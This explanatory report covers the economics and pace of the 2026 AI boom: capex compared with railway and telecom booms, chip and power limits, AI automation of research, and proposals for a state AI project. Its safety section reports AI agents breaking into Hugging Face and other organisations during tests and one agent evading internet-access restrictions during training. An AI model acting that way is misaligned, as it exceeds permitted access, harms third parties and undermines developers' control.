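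Until 2026 the largest companies could pay for AI from their profits. In the first nine months of that year, capital spending at the four companies and Oracle exceeded the cash their businesses generated, for the first time since 2011. The combined shortfall was $14 billion, compared with a surplus of $143.5 billion a year earlier. Microsoft still had cash left over in the third quarter, but Amazon, Alphabet and Meta did not.

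The five companies made up the difference partly by cutting share buybacks by 83%, to $13.6 billion. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that the companies also issued $218 billion of bonds in those nine months, equal to 39% of their capex.

Some of the reported profits do not provide cash for construction. Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, mainly because its stake in Anthropic had become more valuable. Amazon cannot spend that gain unless it sells shares in Anthropic or borrows against them. The valuations are also volatile. In September, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March.

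### Railways and telecoms

Earlier private investment booms reached larger shares of the economy than AI has so far. The financial historian Ahamed (2026) estimates in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* that American railway construction averaged about 2.5% of GDP through the 1870s and 1880s. It peaked at nearly 5% in the early 1870s, when companies spent $400 million a year. Investment in information technology rose from 3% of GDP in 1995 to nearly 5% in 2000, as companies laid fibre-optic cable for the internet.

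AI spending has grown faster than technology spending did in the 1990s, an ordinary private boom, but more slowly than spending on the Manhattan Project. Between 1995 and 2000, technology spending rose from 3% to 5% of American GDP while the economy grew by about a third before adjusting for inflation, so the spending slightly more than doubled in five years. The four companies' capex has more than doubled since 2024.

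A chart by the investment company Vanguard compares how much each boom raised investment as a share of GDP. Between its third and fourth years, AI investment was up by about 1.1 percentage points. Railways and post-war car manufacturing both peaked at about 1.3 points near their fifth year, and telecoms peaked at about 1.2 points between the fifth and sixth. Oil and gas reached a similar peak about as early as AI reached its current level, so AI is rising faster than most of these booms did, but not all of them.

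Vanguard's increase is smaller than the 1.8 points implied by the four companies' capex, which includes spending abroad. Its railway figure also differs greatly from Ahamed's 5%, because it measures the change from the start of the boom, while his measures the total.

Private booms are a better guide than the Manhattan Project to how AI spending might end. AI investors expect a return and may stop before anyone has built AGI, whereas the government kept paying for the bomb as its cost rose. The companies mostly present their spending as investment in their cloud businesses. Fitzgerald found no mention of superintelligence in what Amazon and Alphabet told investors about the third quarter.

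The failure of Jay Cooke's bank shows how a rapid rise in private investment can stop. Cooke, a railway banker, had promised to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific, a line from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast. By early 1873 he had raised $14 million, partly because the Franco-Prussian War had made European investors less willing to buy American securities. He began lending the railway his own bank's deposits, which customers could withdraw at any time. On 18 September 1873, the large New York banks refused to lend him any more and his bank closed. Within two years, a third of American railway bonds had stopped paying interest and construction of new lines had almost ceased.

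Ahamed fears that AI could suffer a similar crisis, since companies have begun to borrow and each has reason to keep spending even if it thinks the industry is building too much. But railways raised more than three-quarters of their money by selling bonds, a much larger share than the biggest technology companies have borrowed so far. The technology companies also make large profits from advertising, software and retail, while by late 1872 barely 100 of 350 railway companies were paying dividends. His argument is stronger for Oracle and for developers that depend on new investors.

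EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) describes three ways in which the boom could end badly for investors. AI could improve less than they expect, or businesses could take longer to find uses for it. AI could work well but earn little for the companies that build it, because competition lowers prices. Or a few companies could take most of the market while the others fail. Only the first depends on the technology falling short of expectations, so a fall in AI investment would not by itself show that technical progress had stopped.

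The four companies lost nearly $900 billion in market value after the third-quarter results, and Alphabet's shares fell 13%. Oracle promised to raise no more than $20 billion of additional financing for AI through its 2030 fiscal year. But Amazon and Alphabet both said they would spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably reach $1 trillion that year. This would be about 3% of GDP, but growth would slow sharply from 2026, to 37%. Bank of America's estimate goes up to $1.16 trillion.

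Investors can't stop all AI spending at once. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, along with $152 billion of leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. Congress can cancel a public programme, so a company with long contracts may find it harder to stop spending than a government does.

After a crash, AI's physical assets would probably be less useful than those of earlier booms. Ahamed estimates that the crisis of 1873 delayed the railway network by about half a decade. The existing track was still there when investors returned. If AI investment stopped for five years, the buildings and power connections would remain, but most of the chips would be near the end of their useful lives.

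### Researchers, students and attention

Spending at the large technology companies has grown much faster than their workforces. According to Apricitas, American technology companies cut about 20,000 jobs in the year before its report while increasing their property and equipment by more than $215 billion. Microsoft offered voluntary redundancy to about 60,000 employees in 2026, partly to free up money. By contrast, the Manhattan Project's workforce grew along with its spending.

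Company payrolls understate the number of people working on AI. They leave out the contractors who build data centres and the workers in Taiwan who make the chips, whereas the Manhattan Project's peak of 125,310 employees included construction crews. Payroll totals also don't rise when an engineer moves from advertising to AI within the same company.

Conference submissions give some idea of how quickly research has grown. Main-track submissions to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, rose by 75% in two years, from 12,343 in 2023 to 21,575 in 2025. The four companies' capex rose by about 170% over the same period. The number of researchers may have grown even less than submissions, because one person can submit several papers and AI tools make papers quicker to write.

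Training takes too long for the number of specialists to have caught up. Students who began a four-year degree in autumn 2023, the first full intake after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, will graduate in 2027. Most of those who go on to a doctorate will finish in the 2030s. Until then, companies can hire from other fields or from abroad, or pay more for existing researchers.

AI companies have certainly paid more for researchers, and EconoFact calls the rise in pay for the leading ones an "explosion". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though he was describing a competitor. Goolsbee's work on research funding would predict such a rise in pay when the supply of scientists is nearly fixed.

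Researchers' high pay does little to limit total spending, because computers cost so much more. Paying 1,000 researchers $10 million a year each would cost $10 billion, or 1.4% of the four companies' planned capex for 2026. Scientific work was also a small part of the Manhattan Project's budget.

Businesses have adopted AI more gradually than investors have funded it. By early 2026 about 18% of American firms said they used AI directly in their operations, according to Apricitas, and the share reached 30% among the largest firms and in some industries. These surveys leave out employees who use AI on their own initiative. They also count firms that have tried one chatbot the same as firms that have reorganised their work around AI, so they are a weak guide to how much revenue will follow.

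## What limits how fast AI money becomes AI progress

The late deliveries to Microsoft in 2026 show that a company can have the money and still not get working computers on schedule. AI developers also need chips, electricity, buildings and researchers, and a shortage of any one can leave the others idle. Even with all of these, they have to wait for experiments to finish.

### Chips and memory

The world's supply of AI computing has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, or nearly fivefold a year, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Davidson had expected chip production to grow only about 25% a year under strong demand. Both figures can be right, because AI developers took over chipmaking capacity that already existed, much as the Manhattan Project drew on the war economy. Before ChatGPT, manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics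 processors a year, mostly for video games, and a chip factory can switch to a new design fairly easily.

This kind of growth slows as AI takes up more of the industry. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the supply of AI chips now grows 3.3-fold a year. If the two counts are comparable, the slowdown has already begun. Memory prices more than tripled in a year, which also suggests a shortage. AI servers compete with phones and laptops for memory, so at first a higher price mostly moves memory from one buyer to another.

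Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, faster than the chip supply. Developers can keep that up only by giving the largest training run more time or a larger share of the world's chips. If runs didn't get longer, that share would have to rise by half every year, for example from 1% to 10% in five and a half years. The developer would be taking many of those chips away from paying customers.

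### Power and construction

In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI built its first Colossus cluster in about four months. It used an empty factory in Memphis and brought in gas turbines while it waited for a larger grid connection. A data centre that draws a gigawatt usually takes one to two years to build, about as long as Hanford took to deliver its first plutonium.

The Stargate project shows how far construction can lag behind an announcement. Its backers announced $500 billion of data centres in January 2025. Fifteen months later, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted 0.3 gigawatts in operation, at Abilene in Texas, and six more American sites under construction. The operating capacity was about 3% of the more than 9 gigawatts that Epoch AI projects by 2029. It would have to double every nine months to reach 9 gigawatts at the end of that year.

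Electricity is a small part of the cost of a data centre, but a late connection is expensive. By Epoch AI's estimate, a one-gigawatt site costs about $38 billion up front. Suppose 70% of that buys equipment that lasts six years. If the equipment waits six months for power, it loses a twelfth of its useful life:

0.7 × $38 billion ÷ 12 ≈ $2.2 billion

That is more than two years of the site's operating costs, so a developer might pay heavily for turbines rather than wait for the grid.

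The Decoder reports that Anthropic considered a scenario in which shortages of energy and chips slow AI down, and thought it unlikely because its measurements showed no flattening. Those measurements are weak evidence about the future, because a developer that has already secured its chips and power for the next year will keep making progress during that year even if it cannot get more.

### Researchers

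Total staff at the leading AI developers, including sales and support, grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected. At that rate, staff numbers rise tenfold in two to three and a half years, fast enough to count as a mobilisation. But these companies mostly hired people who already had the skills, so the number of capable researchers in the world grew far more slowly and pay rose, in line with Goolsbee's work.

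Researchers may account for a larger share of the cost in AI than they did in the atomic project. A 2024 estimate put their pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model, whereas scientific work made up 8% of the Manhattan Project's budget. Researchers' share of AI costs has probably fallen since then, because spending on computing has risen quickly.

### Experiments and training runs

A model's final training run follows a long series of experiments, which is why final runs used so little of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar proportions for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly published models.

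OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how an improvement reaches a core training run. Researchers design it, write tests for it, build the software to try it at scale, look for bugs and unsafe behaviour, and add it to the run if it works. A failure at any step can hold up the rest. More chips let researchers try more ideas at once, but they still have to wait for the results of small experiments before they know which large ones are worth running.

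The whole sequence can take years. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describes GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, as the result of two years of research. A company can finish models much more often than that because it runs several projects at once. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The gaps between them do not show how long each one took.

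### AI as research labour

The earlier mobilisations had to recruit or train every scientist they used. AI developers can also buy computing power to automate part of the research, without waiting for new researchers to be trained. If this works well enough, progress will be limited less by the number of researchers and more by the supply of chips.

OpenAI's researchers already make heavy use of coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. Before June 2026 the agents ran for fewer hours in total than the researchers worked. By mid-August they were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices in October, up from $1,500 in September, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. These figures measure how much the agents ran, and an hour of an agent's time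 may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a researcher's.

In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means AL4 on a scale devised by Epoch AI, where Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least does large parts of a task under close direction, but none was at AL5.

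Anthropic produced these figures about itself from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that developers have no standard method for producing such figures and that AI systems may be unreliable judges of AI's work. The share also depends on how one divides research into tasks, and one decision about what to try next may matter more than a thousand routine tasks.

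OpenAI made a different claim the same month, saying it had built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours, and high-level planning was a tiny part of what the agents produced.

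OpenAI's figures for October, published on 18 November, showed rapid but uneven improvement:

| Work done without human help | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Agents that fail at most day-long tasks when left alone still need a lot of supervision. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) also reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate.

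Most of the important ideas still came from people. OpenAI's researchers credited humans with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers working on pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) said they had developed some ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent. Those working on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all of theirs.

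The investor and writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice. He calculates from the companies' data that agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Forecasts extrapolated from benchmark scores put these task lengths 33 and 41 times higher. Part of this gap comes from his choice of 80%, a demanding standard for work that a researcher will check anyway. An agent that fails half the time can still save time if its failures are quick to spot. His figures are stronger evidence against the idea that agents could soon run research alone than against the idea that they can help researchers.

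### How much faster research is going

Speeding up one part of a process has a limited effect on the whole. The usual formula, Amdahl's law, is

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

where p is the share of the time that a tool affects and s is how much faster it makes that part. If Claude finished 26% of the work instantly and left everything else unchanged, research would go only 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. At Anthropic, human code review became the constraint once Claude was writing most of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*

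Estimates of the overall speed-up at Anthropic rose during the autumn. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety report published with the model in September, the company did not find a sustained twofold speed-up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the estimate in that card as at least 1.5 times, and the estimate in the later card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, as about 1.7 times.

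METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, then published an outside review on 5 November, after its staff had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on its own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After allowing for other sources of uncertainty, METR estimated that the true pace was between 1.3 and 3 times the earlier one, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very unsure of that number.

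In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a far larger estimate for their own work, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, but the two estimates need not conflict. By Amdahl's law, a 12-fold gain on about half of the work would make the whole process 1.9 times as fast.

METR's conclusion is hard to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprinted a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. METR also warned that its index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would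 make the later pace look more impressive.

Naam also suggests that Anthropic sped up partly because it was catching up with its competitors. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR was confident that training compute had not grown faster than before, but Anthropic could still have spent more on other inputs, such as experiments, data or staff.

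OpenAI's data show a much smaller change. Its internal version of Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is only 17% faster than Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year since late 2024, and some of the gap could come from differences in method. A twofold speed-up at one company is therefore plausible, but the evidence for a similar change across the industry is weak.

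### When research would sustain its own acceleration

Better AI can help researchers build still better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating even if developers added no more people or computing. Their condition is a product of three quantities:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1

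The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises as developers need less computing to reach a given level of capability.

Using Epoch AI's index, they calculate that the condition holds if each extra point of capability makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9%, so the feedback is not yet self-sustaining. It is still substantial. Dividing 9 by 15 gives a feedback strength of 0.6, meaning that each improvement leads to a further one 60% as large:

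1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5

In this simplified version, new people and computing would eventually produce 2.5 times as much progress with AI as without it, but progress would slow if those inputs stopped growing.

Both percentages are uncertain. The 9% relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and those reports may be too optimistic. Compounded over 15 points, about a year of progress, it would make research 3.6 times as productive. The 15% depends on the return to research, which nobody outside the companies can measure well. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold a year for pretraining small models to tenfold for the whole development process. If research effort grows threefold a year, the return is

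ln 1.5 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.4, or ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1

This range is wider than the gap between 9% and 15%, so better data on this one quantity could reverse the conclusion. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of computing, and AI makes only the first one 100 times more efficient. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, and further improvements to the first process can save at most another 0.5. AI might similarly bring rapid gains in work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster, while slower progress on the basic design of models limits the overall gain.

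Other researchers expect shortages to matter less. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other fields, and growth becomes explosive within six years. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) says it is not clear that known bottlenecks are strong enough to prevent very fast gains once AI research is fully automated. Neither argument implies that full automation is close, and OpenAI's success rates suggest that a lot of work remains.

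### Spending and measured progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many AI tests on a single scale. The best model's score has risen at a steady rate of about 15 points a year since 2024, while the yearly capital spending of the four largest technology companies has nearly tripled.

Whether this is as poor value as it looks depends on the scale used to measure progress. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to a doubling in the length of task that AI can complete with 80% success on METR's tests. Fifteen points a year would then mean three doublings, so task length would grow eightfold in one year and 64-fold in two, far more than spending did. Progress can therefore appear slower or faster than the growth in spending, and no one has established which scale better reflects the value of AI.

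Spending also takes time to have an effect. Most new equipment starts work soon after delivery, but a large site takes one to two years to build, and researchers then need months or years to use the computing power to produce a better model. Some of the money spent in 2026 can't affect the index until 2028, and the equipment that serves customers may never affect it.

Nobody knows how fast AI would have progressed with less money. In most industries ideas become harder to find, so steady progress takes more and more research effort. If the same is true of AI, progress might have slowed sharply without the extra spending. But new methods can raise scores without a matching rise in spending. In April 2026 Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

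OpenAI's figures on pretraining suggest how long the delay can be. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published scores for log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports a score of about 0.91 for GPT-4. Almost three years later, GPT-5.2 scored about the same, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Scores then improved steeply in 2026, which OpenAI attributes mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation.

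This measure leaves out later training, which produced most of OpenAI's progress in the two years to late 2025. If OpenAI is right, an observer using the measure at that point could have concluded that two years of rising spending had achieved nothing. The philosopher Toby Ord, who also wrote the comparison of atomic programmes, worries that the curve may owe its shape to how OpenAI measured it.

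### Safety as a limit on speed

Developers also slowed down in 2026 because they could not control their systems well enough. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI shut down part of its training infrastructure on 20 July and restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success) on the latest models it planned to release.

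On 7 August OpenAI further restricted its Astra models because they might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra in the training analysed fell by 59.2%, while the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips and that the total fell by only about 2%. Restricting one model can therefore delay that model while barely reducing the amount of AI research.

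Anthropic had similar trouble. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. It stopped external hacking tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI announced a second, broader pause in September, after an agent evaded restrictions on its internet access during training. The company said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools, and it shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, less than eight weeks after announcing the pause. Even if all progress had stopped for two months, the loss would have been about 2.5 points on Epoch AI's index, based on the usual rate of progress. By comparison, the Manhattan Project's electromagnetic plant started four months late.

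The permanent overhead of safety work looks modest so far. In one week of July, about 6% of the computing Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*, a Ukrainian news report, says that monitoring at OpenAI can take about 20% as much computing as the work it checks. If chip supply grows 3.3-fold a year, it makes up for a 20% overhead in less than two months. Researchers' time is harder to expand. The time OpenAI's researchers spent on safety and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) rose 77% between January and September, partly because people moved from other research.

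In his 12 September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a deliberate slowdown. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, having the companies coordinate their pace, and seeking cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI promised to match it. The Indian Express reports that Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI also supported the call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, opposed it.

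METR's review found no sign that Anthropic had slowed by the end of October. Seven weeks is a short time to judge, and some of the models METR examined were already in training when Amodei wrote. But a company that slows alone may lose its lead, so Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators is easier to keep than a commitment to slow down.

Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on a limit, set partly by log-perplexity, and not train models beyond it until they can monitor AI behaviour better. He thinks this is urgent because automated research could produce many pretraining advances in quick succession as soon as 2027, and he doubts that AI will speed up safety work as much.

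Scores from different companies are hard to compare because they depend on the test data and on how each model divides text into pieces. Before developers could tell whether others were keeping to a limit on pretraining, they would have to agree on common tests and let outsiders check the results, including those for unreleased models. Such a limit would also not have covered most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025.

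## Proposals for a state AI project and the dispute over the atomic analogy, 2024–2026

Besides imposing a common limit on AI developers, a government could take charge of AI development itself. A state AI project is a government-led programme that pools AI resources in pursuit of AGI, and its supporters often call it a "Manhattan Project for AI". By November 2026, American officials had used the comparison many times but had not publicly started such a project.

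The idea of a state AI project is older than the current boom. *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, by Martin and Halina, responded to calls for a crash effort from Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, and Ron Brachman, a former DARPA official. DARPA had recently promised $2 billion for AI over five years, an amount the four largest technology companies spent on capital expenditure every day in 2026.

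### From an essay to a task force

In *IV. The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, the leading companies to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site. The government could work with the companies through contracts or a joint venture, much as the Defense Department works with Boeing, without nationalising them.

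Aschenbrenner's model for how this would happen was the start of the Covid pandemic. Few American officials took the virus seriously in late February 2020, yet within weeks Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. He thought the response to AI would be just as late, clumsy and sudden, perhaps after an AI system hacked critical infrastructure. The example shows how fast Congress can provide money, but most of the Covid money went to households and businesses, which could spend it without new laboratories or scientists, and less than 1% went to Operation Warp Speed.

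The first official proposal came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which can only advise Congress. Its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The commission also wanted Congress to let the government sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and asked for a "DX" rating on their supplies. Suppliers must fill DX orders before any others, a modern version of the priority ratings that Groves obtained in 1942. The commission did not name a sum.

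Energy Department officials soon adopted the comparison. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026). That November, Trump signed an order, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, which compared the new programme to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition.

The Genesis Mission had a much narrower purpose than the commission's proposal. Trump ordered the Energy Department to connect federal supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories on one platform, and to use AI on it to speed up research in fields such as nuclear energy and materials. The department had 270 days, until August 2026, to demonstrate the platform on at least one problem. The order gave it no new money and no power to take over private computers. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million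 for the mission, about as much as the four largest technology companies spent on capital expenditure every four hours in 2026.

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* names three other leaders, who run the Federal Trade Commission, the federal personnel office and the Pentagon's research. They are to coordinate federal policy and consult companies, public-interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), they have 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to recommend what role the government should play.

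The name is misleading, because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability. In an order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), Trump told federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence". For now the two terms have the same legal definition, so an ordinary chatbot counts as "super intelligence" in federal documents.

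Clayton's early priorities were those of a regulator. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that he was considering whether to make developers report incidents, after Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. The Justice Department created its own task force to coordinate prosecutions and protect American AI from misuse. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists the task force's six functions, all of which concern law enforcement or policy advice.

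| Proposal | Powers | Money | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's "Project", June 2024 | Merger of the leading companies' work under government direction | Trillions of dollars from Congress | A forecast for 2026–28 |
| US-China Commission, November 2024 | Multi-year contracts and top priority for supplies | No sum named | Advice to Congress |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Links federal computers, data and laboratories | No new money in the order; over $320 million announced in December 2025 | A programme for science, not for AGI |
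| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Coordinates policy and recommends new measures | None for building AI in its announced mandate | Recommendations due around February 2027 |

One of Aschenbrenner's triggers has arguably occurred. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the government responded with a voluntary accord and a task force. His forecast runs to 2028, so it could still come true, but a crash project would need money from Congress, where the Democrats won majorities in November. Engadget expects them to investigate the AI companies' dealings with Trump (*DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026).

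### How large a training run the state could buy

In July 2025 Berg and Ho estimated what a state AI project could achieve by the end of 2027 with ample political support. They assumed that it would consolidate private computing resources and spend the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project ($122 billion a year) or NASA in the Apollo years ($244 billion a year). They were not predicting or recommending such a project.

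Their first calculation converts the larger budget into training compute. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second for each dollar it costs. Berg and Ho assumed that 80% of the budget would buy hardware for three years and that chips would improve by 30% a year for the same money:

0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10²² operations per second

They then assumed a training run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, in which the chips reach 40% of their theoretical speed. A less precise number format doubles that speed:

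1.7 × 10²² × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The smaller budget would buy half as much.

Their second calculation starts from Nvidia's sales. They valued the AI training hardware already in the United States at $99 billion and projected purchases of about $230 billion a year. A project that controlled nearly all of it would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s. They put a 100-day run on these chips at 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which looks too high. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so with the assumptions of the first calculation the result is

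27 million × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP

This agrees with their headline estimate of 2 × 10²⁹. Such a run would be about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's and 500 times the size of that of Grok 3, an xAI model from February 2025 and the largest at the time.

Berg and Ho thought this would put the project about two years ahead of schedule. An earlier Epoch AI study had assumed that training compute would grow fourfold each year. At that rate, a 500-fold increase takes 4.5 years, and developers would reach the same size in the middle of 2029. With Epoch AI's newer figure of fivefold growth, they would reach it by the end of 2028, and the project would be only a year ahead.

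### The electricity estimate

Berg and Ho calculated that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average demand. Power plants above 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build. But American companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could claim it under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president put urgent orders first. The government could also expand a site already under construction, such as Abilene, and requisition electricity from nearby plants.

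The 7.4 gigawatts is probably too low. A server with eight H100s needs 10,200 watts, so 27 million would need about 34 gigawatts, or 38 with cooling and other overheads. Newer chips that do the same work for less power would roughly halve this. To reach 7.4 gigawatts, Berg and Ho also had to multiply by the 40% utilisation rate. But a chip running at 40% of its theoretical speed uses much more than 40% of its rated power, partly because moving data takes energy too. If the chips drew three-quarters of their rated power, the project would need

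7.4 × 0.75 ÷ 0.4 ≈ 14 gigawatts

This is well above the 8.8 gigawatts of planned gas capacity. The project could spread the chips over several sites, an option Berg and Ho left out to test the hardest case. But electricity still looks like a more serious limit than they concluded.

They also gave several reasons the estimate might be too optimistic. A war over Taiwan, which might be what prompts the project, would cut off the supply of chips. Government purchases could raise prices, and the trial runs needed before a much larger training run would take time.

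### What a state project would add now

Private spending has already passed Berg and Ho's budget of $244 billion. After subtracting $150 billion a year for ordinary business, the four companies' capital spending was about $260 billion in 2025 and about $580 billion in 2026. An extra $244 billion from Congress in 2026 would have raised that year's total by 42%. At that year's growth rate, the companies would add as much themselves in just over five months.

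The government would also buy from the same chipmakers as other buyers. If the chipmakers could not increase production, its purchases would raise prices or leave fewer chips for others, much as research funding raises scientists' pay when few new scientists are available. A state project that added $244 billion of spending could therefore add much less than that amount of computing.

Pooling would have a clearer effect. Berg and Ho estimated that it would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, even if the government bought nothing new. With training compute growing fivefold a year, that equals 10 to 12 months of growth. The gain would happen only once, because after the merger the project could grow no faster than the supply of chips.

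Even that gain assumes that the government would take computers away from paying customers, and that a much larger training run is the best use for them. OpenAI used about a tenth of its research computing for final training runs in 2024. It could have made those runs several times larger without buying more chips, so it presumably valued experiments more than larger runs. A state project would probably make a similar choice, using the extra computers for many more experiments and a somewhat larger training run.

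Pooling could make those experiments more productive by removing duplicates. Suppose five companies each test 100 ideas, and 60 of the ideas are the same at every company. Together they run 500 experiments but test only

60 + 5 × 40 = 260 ideas

A single project could use the same computers to test 500 ideas, nearly twice as many. The real gain would be smaller, because researchers usually try the most promising ideas first and some repetition catches errors.

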